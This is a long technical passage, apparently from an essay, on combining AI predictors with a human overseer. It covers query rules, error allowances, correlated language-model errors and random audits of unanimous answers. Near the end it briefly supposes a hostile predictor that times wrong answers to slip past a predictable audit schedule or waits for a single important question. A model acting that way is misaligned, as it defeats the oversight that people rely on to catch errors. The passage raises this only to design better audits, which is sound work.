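Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a misleading receipt, makes all five predictors wrong on 2% of questions, and that they err independently on the rest just often enough to keep each one's overall error rate at 10%. All five are then wrong on slightly more than 2% of questions. At 100,000 questions a day, that is about 2,000 errors instead of one, and adding more predictors with the same weakness can't bring the number below 2,000.

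The models in the pool with the shared weakness also disagree less often, on 34% of questions instead of 41%. A manager who watched only the number of queries would think it was the better pool.

### Three models on 1,189 yes/no questions

Prediction markets pay out according to whether an event happened, so someone has to decide whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave this job to three language models from different companies: GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Some tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano, so it isn't certain which OpenAI model was used. The questions came from markets that had closed since May 2025, and all three models saw the same search results.

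Each model was wrong on 18% or 19% of the questions. The table shows the actual results for a system that keeps all three models and queries a human whenever they disagree, alongside the results expected if the models made errors independently at these rates.

| | Share sent to a human | Error rate among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (calculated) | 44% | 1% |
| Measured | 17.7% | 11.7% |
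| Measured, second run | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| Measured, first run, also querying when confidence is low | 52.6% | 2.1% |

In the first run, the models were unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on about 114 of those. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about seven. Deleting models after a wrong answer would not have helped, because only one model would have been left after at most two queries, and none of the three was right much more than 82% of the time.

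The two runs differ more than is ideal, given that the models answered independently in both. Many questions also share a market, with only 703 markets in total, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of questions.

Some of the shared errors came from the shared search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. All three models answered no because none of the ten sources mentioned him, but he did host one. In another case, the sources contained the evidence, but the models all read it too strictly. The sources implied that a budget bill would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, more than the $800 billion in the question, but the models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

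How often models disagree on a topic is a poor guide to how reliable their unanimous answers are. The models disagreed on 13% of sports questions and 20% of questions about companies, a fairly small difference. But of the 50 questions about companies, only ten were disputed and the majority answer was wrong on 21, so at least 11 of the 40 unanimous answers were wrong. For sports, at most 23 of the 234 unanimous answers were wrong.

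The models' own confidence ratings were more useful. If the system also queries the human whenever the average rating is below the median of 0.91, only 12 of the remaining 563 answers are wrong. But this sends more than half of all questions to the human.

In the second run, Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They then agreed on 58 more questions, but 43% of those shared answers were wrong. A system that counted them as unanimous would save 58 queries and make 25 more errors, so the models should answer before they see each other's work.

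### When there are many ways to be wrong

When a question has more than two possible answers, predictors that are all wrong may still disagree and so cause a query. In an older comparison of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 exam problems, so coverage failed on about 1.3% of them. Those 160 problems had ten options each, and all the models picked the same wrong answer on only one. On six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, in which case the answer key, which served as the overseer, was unreliable. With 37 models, however, one model that answers differently is enough to cause a query, and the counts of shared errors don't show how often that would happen.

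Extra options don't help if two models make the same mistakes for the same reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a set of résumés. On the second leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they picked the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. They agreed even more often across all questions. A pool of these two models would therefore query the overseer on fewer than 0.13% of questions, and about 22% of its unanimous answers would be wrong. They are an extreme case, but they have no publicly stated connection, so a company that chose them for variety would have had no warning.

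Transcribing text allows far more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) relies on this to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each field independently, and a human decides only the fields where they differ. A second pair of models and a second human repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

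On a test page with about 380 fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL sent 18.4% of them to a human, and Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 sent 26.3%. The full error rate among the accepted fields is not available, but each pair agreed on at least one error, and both of these errors came from ambiguous print. For example, the name "Taibout" was hyphenated across two lines after "Tai", and Claude, Qwen and Llama all misread it as "Taitbout". Grok read "Taihout", so the field went to the second pair's human, who also chose "Taitbout".

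Yi argues that shared errors should be rare because the first pair's error rates, 8.7% and 4.4%, multiply to less than 0.4%. This assumes that the two models' errors are independent. One page is too small to test that assumption, because even a 0.4% rate would produce only about one shared error among the 310 accepted fields.

On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the shares sent to the two humans were only 12.4% and 14.4%. These shares understate how often the models disagreed, because Yi had already discarded the text columns on which they agreed least. Before Yi discarded them, the models disagreed on 20% and 25% of fields. A human checked 60 of the accepted fields and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%.

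### Juries that must all approve

A pool can also judge existing answers. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) gave 15 open models 82 tasks in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They then used the six most accurate models as judges. Each had written one SQL statement per task, which gave 492 statements to judge. To find out which were correct, the researchers ran each statement on ten databases and compared the results with those of a human-written version.

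A jury accepts a statement only if every member calls it correct, and all other statements go to a human. Some judges working alone accepted more than 60% of the faulty statements. The best juries of two or three accepted somewhat less than 60% of the faulty statements and nearly all of the correct ones. Juries of four or five accepted few faulty statements but also rejected more correct ones, because each extra judge could veto a statement.

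These results omit the share of statements sent to a human and the error rate among accepted statements. That error rate can't be calculated from the share of faulty statements a jury accepts, because it also depends on how many statements were faulty. Suppose a jury accepts 95% of correct statements and 50% of faulty ones. If a tenth of all statements are faulty, about 5.5% of those it accepts are wrong. If half are faulty, about 34% are.

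Some of these juries included the model that had written the statement. Strong models judged their own work well, but CodeLlama 34B, one of the weaker models, was about as likely to accept its faulty statements as its correct ones.

### Asking the same model ten times

A company with only one model might ask it each question several times and treat matching answers as agreement. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from a system that runs crystal simulations. When an automatic check fails, a language model either picks a repair from a list or stops the run and refers it to a human. The researchers tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 53 such failures, giving each model each failure ten times.

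The models were much more consistent than accurate. With the fuller instructions, between 92% and 99.8% of a model's answers matched its most common answer to the same case, but only 72% to 91% were correct.

For one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, the two numbers were 99.8% and 88.5%. This means only one of the 530 answers differed from the rest, so all ten answers must have matched in 52 of the 53 cases. A system that queried a human on any mismatch would have done so in one case (1.9%), and six of the 52 unanimous answers (11.5%) would have been wrong. The researchers classed only one of those six as harmful. For the other models, the published averages aren't enough to calculate either the share of cases sent to a human or the error rate among unanimous answers.

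Asking a model the same question again reveals only the errors that vary between attempts. A model that misunderstands the instructions or lacks some fact will usually repeat its mistake. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) also concludes that agreement is not a reliable sign of confidence, and cites an audit in which agreement was least informative for overconfident frontier models.

### What a second model family adds

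In one of the crystal simulation cases, using models from different companies did not prevent a shared mistake. The correct option on the list was to stop, but the nine models chose to calculate more points in 89 of 90 attempts. When Manna and colleagues added three sentences to the instructions, the models made this mistake in none of 45 attempts. They wrote those sentences after seeing the failures, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on new cases. It does suggest that the shared cause was in the instructions, and that changing models would not have removed it.

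Using models from different families helps a little when the shared errors come from the models themselves. In the first of the prediction-market runs, DeepSeek and Llama were both wrong on 13.5% of questions, while the OpenAI model and Llama were both wrong on 11.2%. Choosing the less similar pair therefore removes about a sixth of the shared errors. If the errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on 3.3% of questions.

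*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time. If their error rates fall to 5% but the correlation rises to 0.8, that figure rises to 81%. The more accurate models are wrong together less often, on about 4% of questions instead of 5.5%, but disagreement reveals only 19% of each model's errors instead of 45%.

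Pairing a model with people may lead to fewer shared errors than pairing it with another model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for pairs made up of a model and a group of three people. At least one of the two models was right on 74.9% of the test questions. When a model was paired with a group of people, at least one of the two was right on 78.1% to 79.1%, even though the people were slightly less accurate than the models.

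Coverage still failed on more than a fifth of the questions for every pair. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so failures should be less common on easier work. The figures also don't show how often two answers matched, so they can't be used to work out what share of questions would go to the overseer or how often unanimous answers were wrong.

The advantage of asking people shrank when they saw the model's suggestions first. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right 36.7% of the time by themselves, but only 20.6% of the time when they chose from up to three answers that Sonnet had proposed. On questions that Sonnet got right, the suggestions made them more accurate. The comparison was not randomized, but it gives the refund company a good reason to hide the predictors' answers until the reviewer has decided. The results also suggest that people asked about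 difficult questions may be far from the error-free overseer that the proofs assume.

### Choosing a pool for coverage

Suppose a company can choose five of 50 available models. The five most accurate ones may all fail on the same questions. *Greedy selection* starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model that correctly answers the most questions that every model chosen so far gets wrong.

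*Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a classic result about greedy selection. If every model's result on every question is known, the greedy pool has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the coverage of the best pool of the same size.

Adding all the models in the best five-model pool to the greedy pool would close the gap in coverage between the two, so at least one of those models would close at least a fifth of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so each step leaves at most four-fifths of the gap. After five steps, at most 0.8⁵ of the original gap is left, or 33%. For larger pools, this fraction rises toward 1/e, about 37%.

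Greedy selection can come close to this limit. Suppose a company wants two models and has 100 test questions. Model A is right on questions 1 to 50, B on 51 to 100, and C on 25 to 76. The greedy method takes C first because it is right on the most questions, 52, and then gains only 24 more from either A or B. This pool covers 76 questions, while A and B together would cover all 100. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e.

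For a company that can't accept errors on even 1% of its questions, a guarantee of 63% is nearly useless. Choosing more models improves the guarantee. By the same argument, 15 greedy choices cover at least 95% of what the best five would, but 15 models will usually disagree more often than five and so require more queries.

Neoh and colleagues run fewer tests by trying new candidates only on questions that the current pool gets wrong. If three models have been chosen from 50 and all three fail on 50 of 1,000 questions, testing the other 47 takes 2,350 tests instead of 47,000, plus at most 3,000 to find the failures. Their method also drops weak candidates early. These steps save computing time but little of the reviewer's time, because one answer from the reviewer is enough to score all 50 models on a question.

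Their coverage measure counts a question as a success if at least one member of the pool is right. This makes sense for tasks such as writing proofs, where someone can check the candidates and keep a good one. For yes/no questions, coverage alone is the wrong target, because two predictors that always contradict each other have full coverage but cause a query to the overseer on every question.

The company should therefore also count the queries that each new model would cause. In the first prediction-market run, adding the OpenAI model to DeepSeek and Llama would have prevented about 47 unanimous errors and caused about 101 more queries, or roughly two queries per error prevented. That may be worthwhile, even though all three models still agreed on the wrong answer to 114 questions.

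Estimating coverage precisely takes a lot of data. The worst-case bound of Neoh and colleagues requires about 243,000 test questions to choose five models out of 50 and come within one percentage point of the greedy guarantee with 95% confidence. For the company with 100,000 questions a day, one percentage point is still 1,000 questions a day.

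## Choosing an error allowance when the best predictor makes few errors

A company needs a rule for when to delete a predictor, however it picks its pool. Deleting a predictor after one error can be too strict, but never deleting any can take too many queries. Arbital suggests listening only to the experts "who have done well so far", but doesn't define "well". One way to define it is with the error allowance ℓ, the limit on the best predictor's errors.

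### Deleting a predictor after ℓ + 1 errors

Under query-only feedback, the system can count a predictor's errors only on the questions it puts to the overseer. It starts every count at zero and handles each question as follows:

1. If the remaining predictors agree, output their unanimous answer.
2. If they disagree, query the overseer and output the overseer's answer.
3. After a query, add one to the count of every predictor that gave a different answer from the overseer's.
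4. Delete any predictor whose count has reached ℓ + 1.

With ℓ = 0, this is the original procedure.

In the earlier run where A was wrong only on the first of 1,000 questions and B was right only on that one, the original procedure made 999 errors. With ℓ = 1, the first query raises A's error count to one, and the system keeps A. A and B also disagree on the second and third questions, and B is wrong on both, so the system deletes B. A then answers the other 997 questions correctly, so the system makes three queries and no errors.

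To bound the system's errors, let b be a predictor that makes at most ℓ errors in the whole run. Its count never reaches ℓ + 1, so the system never deletes it. Whenever the system gives a wrong unanimous answer, b is wrong too, so the system makes at most ℓ errors.

Each query adds at least one to the sum of all the counts, because two different answers can't both be true. The count of b never exceeds ℓ, and each of the other N − 1 counts stops at ℓ + 1. The number of queries is therefore at most

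(N − 1)(ℓ + 1) + ℓ = N(ℓ + 1) − 1.

For a pool of ten, this is 9 queries with ℓ = 0, 39 with ℓ = 3 and 109 with ℓ = 10.

An adversary can reach this limit if the pool consists of singletons. It asks about b's account ℓ times and about each of the others ℓ + 1 times. The true answer is always no, so each question adds one to a single predictor's error count.

The system makes no errors in this run, because b is wrong only on disputed questions, where the overseer supplies the answer. More generally, each of b's errors can either raise a count or contribute to a wrong unanimous answer, but not both. The total number of errors and queries therefore never exceeds N(ℓ + 1) − 1.

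If the allowance is too high, the system still errs only when the best predictor does, but each unnecessary unit of allowance can add N − 1 queries. Setting it too low is more dangerous, because the system may then delete the best predictor.

### When the system sees every true answer

Under full feedback, the company doesn't have to choose an allowance. The system counts every predictor's errors on every question and never deletes any predictor. It uses only the *leaders*, the predictors with the fewest errors so far. If the leaders agree, it gives their answer; otherwise, it queries the overseer.

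Suppose the leaders have m errors each. If they agree on a wrong answer, each then has m + 1 errors. Every other predictor already had at least that many, so the lowest count in the pool rises by one. That count can never exceed the number of errors the best predictor makes, so the system makes at most ℓ errors.

When the leaders disagree, at least one of them is wrong and drops out of the lead. With at most N leaders to begin with, this can happen at most N − 1 times before the lowest count rises. That count takes at most ℓ + 1 different values, from 0 to ℓ, so the system makes at most

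(ℓ + 1)(N − 1)

queries. Here ℓ can be the exact number of errors that the best predictor turns out to make, which nobody needs to know in advance.

In the run with A and B, both lead at first. They disagree on the first question, so the system queries the overseer, and A falls behind. B then leads alone and gets the second question wrong, which ties them at one error each. They disagree on the third question, so the system queries the overseer again, and B falls behind permanently. The system has made two queries and one error, exactly the limits for N = 2 and ℓ = 1.

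For yes/no questions, the lowest error count among the predictors rises only when the system itself makes an error. So until the system makes its first error, at least one predictor has made no errors, and the system has made at most N − 1 queries.

The rule doesn't work under query-only feedback. After the first question, B is the only leader, so the system stops querying and never detects B's 999 errors. With this feedback, the system has to keep checking whether predictors that have fallen behind disagree with the leader, because one of them may be the only predictor whose disagreement would trigger a query and reveal the leader's errors.

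### Guessing instead of querying

Balsubramani notes that any limit on queries also gives a limit on errors, because a system can guess wherever it would have queried. A system that follows the leaders and guesses instead of querying makes at most (ℓ + 1)(N − 1) + ℓ errors, which again equals N(ℓ + 1) − 1.

With a better guessing rule, the limit is much lower. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, consider systems that never query but see every true answer. Most of their paper concerns systems that can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in each round, but they also prove a limit without that restriction. Let M be the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best such system when one predictor is always correct. If the best predictor is wrong on at most η different questions, the adversary can force at most

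(M + 1)(η + 1) − 1

errors.

A system can achieve this by starting over whenever it runs out of predictors. It begins with the whole pool, uses the best rule for a pool with an always-correct predictor, and drops every predictor that is wrong. When none is left, it restores the whole pool. Between two restarts, it makes at most M + 1 errors, and every predictor is wrong at least once. After η + 1 restarts, every predictor would have been wrong at least η + 1 times, which the assumption rules out. The system can answer repeated questions from memory, so these errors are all on different questions.

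The formula has the same form as N(ℓ + 1) − 1, with M + 1 in place of N. For ten predictors, M is at most 3, the limit for a majority vote. The limits for a pool of ten are then:

| Errors by the best predictor | Queries, query-only feedback | Queries, full feedback | Errors without any queries, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 36 | 15 |
| 10 | 109 | 99 | 43 |

In the two columns with queries, the system makes at most as many errors as the best predictor. With full feedback and ℓ = 3, 36 queries therefore reduce the limit on errors from 15 to 3, which is three queries for each error removed. The ratio is the same in the other two rows, and in general it is (N − 1)/M, whatever the allowance. For 1,000 predictors, M can be as high as 9, and the ratio is then 111. A company that found querying worthwhile for an always-correct predictor should therefore reach the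 same conclusion for an imperfect one, at least if it judges by these limits.

The comparison is rough because the limit of Geneson and colleagues isn't always the best available. For yes/no questions, they also quote an older limit of 4.4035(M + η). With η = 10, the older limit is lower than theirs when M = 9 (83 errors instead of 109) but higher when M = 3 (57 instead of 43).

Some loss is unavoidable without queries. Suppose one predictor always predicts yes and the other always predicts no. An adversary can make a deterministic system that never queries wrong on each of 2ℓ + 1 questions by making the correct answer the opposite of the system's answer. One of the two predictors is right on each question, so the better one makes at most ℓ errors. With the same two predictors, the leaders rule makes at most ℓ errors and uses at most ℓ + 1 queries.

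When questions have more than two possible answers, it also matters whether the system learns the right answer or only that its own was wrong. If it learns only that its answer was wrong, Geneson and colleagues show that the limit on errors grows in proportion to (c ln c)M + cη, where c is the number of possible answers. For some pools, no system can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For example, if a company can approve a refund, refuse it or offer an exchange, a complaint that a refusal was wrong would not show which of the other two answers was right.

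### Allowing more errors than the best predictor makes

No system can limit its queries if it guarantees fewer than ℓ errors, but it can make far fewer queries if it is allowed slightly more than ℓ. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, under full feedback, a system allowed k errors, with k at least ℓ, can keep errors and queries together to at most

e(k + 1)N^(1/(k + 1 − ℓ)),

where e is about 2.718. For an always-correct predictor, ℓ is 0 and this is e times the limit that Sayedi and colleagues give for queries.

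The method extends the construction that turned one fallible predictor into 1,001 rules. For each predictor, it adds every rule that reverses up to ℓ of that predictor's answers, then runs the procedure that is optimal for realizable pools. But the new pool is far too large to list. Reversing up to three answers over 10,000 questions turns a single predictor into about 167 billion rules.

A counting argument shows why a limit exists. Suppose the adversary wants to force t rounds, each a query or an error, on a system that may make k errors. The adversary must keep many different sequences of true answers possible so that it can respond to whatever the system does. Let R(k, t) be the smallest number of sequences it needs.

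On the first question, the adversary must be ready for two cases. If the system queries, the adversary still has to force t − 1 rounds on a system that may make k errors. If the system guesses the answer that the adversary would have revealed, the adversary makes the opposite answer true and has to force t − 1 rounds on a system with k − 1 errors left. The two cases begin with opposite true answers, so they have no sequence in common. Therefore

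R(k, t) ≥ R(k, t − 1) + R(k − 1, t − 1).

When no errors are left, the second term is 1. This rule generates Pascal's triangle, and it gives R(k, t) ≥ 1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1).

The pool limits how many sequences the adversary has available. Once someone knows which predictor is the best and in which rounds it errs, they can work out all the true answers. Over t rounds, there are therefore at most N(1 + t + … + C(t, ℓ)) sequences. The adversary can force t rounds only if

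1 + t + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N(1 + t + … + C(t, ℓ)).

If k is less than ℓ, every term on the left side also appears on the right, so the inequality holds for every t. If k equals ℓ, the left side has one extra term, which eventually becomes the largest. Each further permitted error adds a term that grows even faster, so the limit on t falls steeply.

Solving this inequality directly gives lower limits than the formula. For a pool of 1,000 whose best predictor makes at most three errors, the limits on errors and queries together are:

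| Permitted errors, k | Formula of Zhang and Chaudhuri | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 10,870 | 4,001 |
| 4 | 430 | 143 |
| 5 | 163 | 52 |
| 6 | 107 | 33 |
| 20 | 84 | 20, by guessing every time |

With three permitted errors, the leaders rule makes at most 3,996 queries and three errors, or 3,999 in all, which is slightly better than either figure. The formula is therefore too high here by a factor of almost e. The excess comes from the formula rather than the procedure behind it, because Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic procedure has a lower worst case.

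Allowing a fourth error, one more than the best predictor may make, saves more than 3,800 queries. Allowing a fifth saves only about 90 more. A company willing to make 500 extra queries to avoid one error should therefore allow four errors. In the realizable case, too, the first permitted error saved far more queries than the second.

None of this helps the refund company if it sees its reviewer's answers only when it asks for them. With 1,000 singletons, an adversary that repeats its questions can force any deterministic system that limits its errors to make 999 queries, even if the best predictor makes no errors, so the limits of 430 and 143 can't hold.

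Zhang and Chaudhuri also have a limit for infinite pools with a finite Littlestone dimension d. The system must be allowed at least ℓ + d errors, and errors and queries together are then at most

(k + 1)e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − ℓ − d)).

With d = 1 and ℓ = 3, this is about 110,000 for four permitted errors, 744 for six and 280 for nine. These figures can be far too high for a particular pool. For example, a pool with one singleton for each of an unlimited number of accounts has d = 1, and the true answer can be yes for at most four accounts. A system that remembers past answers and otherwise says no makes at most four errors and needs no queries.

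### When the allowance is too large to help

An allowance of three errors is realistic for short runs or extremely good predictors. A predictor that is wrong on 1% of questions makes about 100 errors in 10,000. With an allowance of ℓ = 100 and query-only feedback, a pool of ten predictors requires at most 1,009 queries. For a pool of 100, the limit is 10,099, which is more than the number of questions, so the guarantee doesn't rule out querying the overseer on every question.

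A longer run doesn't reduce the share of questions that may need a query, because the error allowance has to grow with the run. If the pool has N predictors and the best one is wrong on a share r of the questions, the limit on queries is about Nr times the number of questions. The limit is useful only if the pool has fewer than 1/r predictors, or fewer than 100 at an error rate of 1%. At 100,000 questions a day, a pool of ten whose best predictor has a 1% error rate can still require about 10,000 queries a day.

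The guarantee on errors is also modest. In 10,000 questions, the system may make 100 errors, as many as the best predictor would make alone, without any queries. The system may need up to 1,009 queries because the company doesn't know which predictor is the best.

The actual result depends on how accurate the other predictors are. Suppose the best one is wrong on 1% of questions and the other nine on 10%, all independently. The system deletes each of the nine after a little over 1,000 questions, making about 640 queries in total. The best predictor then answers alone and makes about 90 errors. If all ten are wrong on 1% instead, the system makes about 920 queries but practically no errors, because when one predictor is wrong, another almost always disagrees with it. Good predictors are therefore worth keeping even after the system has identified the best one.

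Real models share too many errors for this to work as well. In Kota's first run on prediction-market questions, the best of the three language models was wrong on about 214 of the 1,189 questions. An allowance of 214 guarantees at most 644 queries and 214 errors. On those answers, the rule would have made 211 queries and about 114 errors. It would never have deleted a model, because each was wrong on only about 100 to 112 of the disputed questions.

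The company can base the allowance on past decisions. Suppose one of its ten predictors was wrong on 50 of 5,000 earlier requests. The forecast for the next 10,000 is then 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 17 because both the past record and the new run are subject to chance. An allowance of 150 would leave a roughly 0.2% chance that this predictor exceeds it, and would raise the limit on queries from 1,009 to 1,509. This assumes that future requests resemble past ones. If the company picked the predictor because it had the best record of the ten, it should probably add a further margin, since part of that record is likely to be luck.

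Full feedback makes larger pools practical again. With 100 predictors and ℓ = 100, the leaders rule may still need 9,999 queries. But if the company accepts 103 errors instead of 100, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula limits errors and queries together to 894. Arranging to see every true answer, even after the refund has gone out, would help a company much more than trimming its pool.

### Predictions that are only approximately right

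Counting errors makes less sense when the answers are amounts of money. A predictor that estimates what the reviewer would pay for a damaged item may be close every time but never exactly right, so it would soon use up any error allowance.

Suppose the best predictor is always within $5 of the reviewer's figure. The system can query the reviewer whenever the highest and lowest remaining predictions are more than $10 apart, then delete every predictor that was off by more than $5. If the four remaining predictions are $40, $44, $49 and $52, the system queries the reviewer. The reviewer says $50, and the system deletes the two predictors that gave $40 and $44.

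Two predictions more than $10 apart can't both be within $5 of the same figure, so every query eliminates at least one predictor and the limit of N − 1 queries still holds. When the system answers without a query, it gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest predictions. The midpoint is at most $5 from the best predictor's figure, which is at most $5 from the reviewer's, so the system's answer is never off by more than $10.

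The system's guaranteed accuracy is worse than the best predictor's by a factor of two, and it can't close that gap while keeping any limit on queries. Suppose one predictor always predicts $40 and another always predicts $50. Whenever the system queries, the reviewer says $45, so both predictors are off by exactly $5 and the system can't learn which is more reliable. When the system answers without querying, the true figure could be $35, which is within $5 of the first prediction, or $55, which is within $5 of the second. Any answer is at least $10 from one of these. To guarantee an error of less than $10, the system must therefore query on every question, even with only two predictors.

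*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) studies this kind of problem for programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to decide how to act. The standard KWIK framework covers only learners that can represent the environment with no errors. Agnostic KWIK learning allows a nonzero approximation error. Szita and Szepesvári show that a program that learns its model efficiently under the new definition can still learn efficiently how to act, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. The pool with two predictors shows one way progress can stall. When no predictor has to be exactly right, the overseer's answer can contradict all of them slightly and eliminate none.

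Efficient methods are rare even without this difficulty. According to Arbital, it is hard to show that a system can learn in the KWIK sense when the possible rules are more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear formulas.

For a finite pool of N predictors, the company can combine the two kinds of tolerance. If the best predictor is within $5 on all but ℓ questions, the system can count as an error any prediction that is off by more than $5, and delete a predictor after its (ℓ + 1)th error. It then makes at most N(ℓ + 1) − 1 queries, and at most ℓ of its own answers are off by more than $10.

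## Auditing unanimous answers when the number of errors is unknown

An error allowance ℓ protects the company only if it is high enough, and under query-only feedback the company can't tell from the system's records that ℓ is too low. With yes/no questions, some predictor will always have at most ℓ recorded errors, however badly the company chose ℓ, because the errors that would reveal the problem occur on unanimous answers, which nobody checks.

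Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out what can be inferred about experts' accuracy from their answers when nobody has the answer key. If two experts disagree, they can't both be entirely right. For example, if one says yes to four of ten yes-or-no questions and the other says yes to seven, they must differ on at least three, so they make at least three errors between them whatever the true answers are. If they agree on all ten, they could both have any score from zero to 100%.

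Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build alarms that don't require the true answers. In one test, the two graders were GPT-4 and the people who had created the dataset. They compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer either answer or declare a tie. The people declared ten ties and GPT-4 declared three. Each grader's totals for the three verdicts were enough to show that at least one grader was right less than about 46% of the time on at least one verdict. GPT-4 actually recognized only about 14% of the ties.

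These alarms depend on disagreement. Once the system has deleted predictors until the survivors agree, someone has to check the unanimous answers directly.

### Checking at random

When the survivors agree on a question, the system queries the overseer with probability q and otherwise gives the unanimous answer. These queries are *audits*.

In the earlier run with two predictors, B was the only survivor and gave 999 wrong answers in a row. If q is 5%, an audit catches B, on average, at its 20th wrong answer. The overseer's answer replaces that one, so about 19 errors reach customers instead of 999. The chance that B's first 59 wrong answers all pass without an audit is just under 5%, and for the first 90 it is just under 1%.

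The audits have to be unpredictable. If the system audited the answer to every 20th question, a hostile predictor that knew the schedule could give wrong answers to the other 19.

The best rate depends on the cost of a query, c, and the cost of an error, e. Suppose a run of T questions contains one failure, after which every unanimous answer is wrong until an audit catches it. The audits cost about qcT and the wrong answers about e/q, so the company wants to minimize

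qcT + e/q.

(Leaving out the wrong answer that the audit corrects lowers the total by e but doesn't change the best q.) The sum is lowest when its two parts are equal, which gives

q = √(e/(cT)).

If there are 10,000 questions and an error costs as much as 25 queries, q is 5%. The company then pays for about 500 audits and 20 errors, and the audits together cost as much as the errors together. q doesn't have to be exact, because doubling or halving it raises the total cost by only 25%.

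In a run of a million questions, the formula gives an audit rate of 0.5%, which means 5,000 audits and about 200 wrong answers. This lower rate makes sense only if the run still contains just one failure. If a new failure begins about every 10,000 questions, the best rate stays at 5% however long the run is.

If each type of request can fail on its own, the company can also apply the formula to each type separately. If a mistake on a business account costs 100 times as much as one on a private account, and the two types of request are equally common, the company should audit the business accounts ten times as often.

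Most failures affect only some of the answers. When the reviewer relaxes the 30-day rule in December, the predictors are wrong only about late returns of opened items. If ten of these arrive during the month, a 5% audit rate has a 60% chance of missing them all.

### What to do when an audit finds an error

If an audit shows that a unanimous answer was wrong, every survivor has made an error. Some predictors deleted earlier may now have equally good records, so the system should be able to bring them back. The leaders rule does this by always using the predictors with the fewest errors so far. The system updates every predictor's error count whenever the overseer answers a question.

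Without audits, this rule never detected B's errors under query-only feedback. With audits, B answers alone only until an audit finds one of its errors, which ties B with A at one error each. A and B disagree on the next question, and B drops out permanently. By then the system has made two queries on disputed questions and about 19 errors. It makes no errors after that.

For any pool, each catch raises the lowest count, which can't exceed ℓ, here the number of errors that the best predictor actually makes. So there are at most ℓ catches, with an average of at most 1/q − 1 errors for each. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

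ℓ(1/q − 1),

and the number of queries on disputed questions is at most (ℓ + 1)(N − 1), as with full feedback. The company doesn't need to know ℓ. If the pool does have an always-correct predictor, ℓ is zero and the system still makes no errors, though it keeps paying for audits.

After an audit catches an error, the company can also look for earlier ones. The system lists the past answers that a restored predictor would have given differently, and the reviewer checks them. In the run with A and B, A contradicts all of B's wrong answers, so the reviewer would find every one.

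Sometimes an audit flags a correct answer because the reviewer made a mistake. If reviewers misjudge 1% of requests, 300 audits of correct answers produce about three false alarms. It is worth getting a second opinion on a flagged answer before changing the pool, since one more reply adds little work compared with the audits.

### What a clean record shows

Audits that find no errors still provide evidence about the error rate. If a share p of the unanimous answers is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean audits put the error rate among unanimous answers below 1% with 95% confidence. Putting it below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean audits. At an audit rate of 5%, these samples require about 6,000 and 60,000 unanimous answers, respectively.

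High error rates take far fewer audits to detect. In Kota's first run with three language models, 114 of 978 unanimous answers were wrong. Auditing 5% of them would involve checking about 49 answers and would find five or six errors on average, with about a 0.2% chance of finding none.

Confirming a very low error rate takes many audits. A company that gets 100,000 questions a day and wants to be confident of fewer than one error a day needs about 300,000 audits that find no errors, the equivalent of the reviewer answering every question for three days.

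The company also has to choose the number of audits in advance. If it restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get 299 clean audits in a row even if the error rate is well above 1%. If it allows for one error from the start, it needs 473 audits to reach the same conclusion.

A clean sample is evidence about the period in which the company took it, not about a policy that changes the following week. It also provides little evidence about a hostile predictor that waits for a single important question to give a wrong answer. If the other survivors agree with that answer, a 5% audit rate has a 5% chance of catching it.

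### Weighting predictors instead of deleting them

The limit of ℓ(1/q − 1) errors is poor when the best predictor makes many errors. If it makes 100 errors in 10,000 questions, the limit at q = 5% is 1,900, which is 19 times as many as that predictor would make alone. This is partly because the system adds one to a predictor's count for every error it detects. It detects every error on disputed questions but only one in 20 on unanimous ones, so an error that an audit finds should count about 20 times as much.

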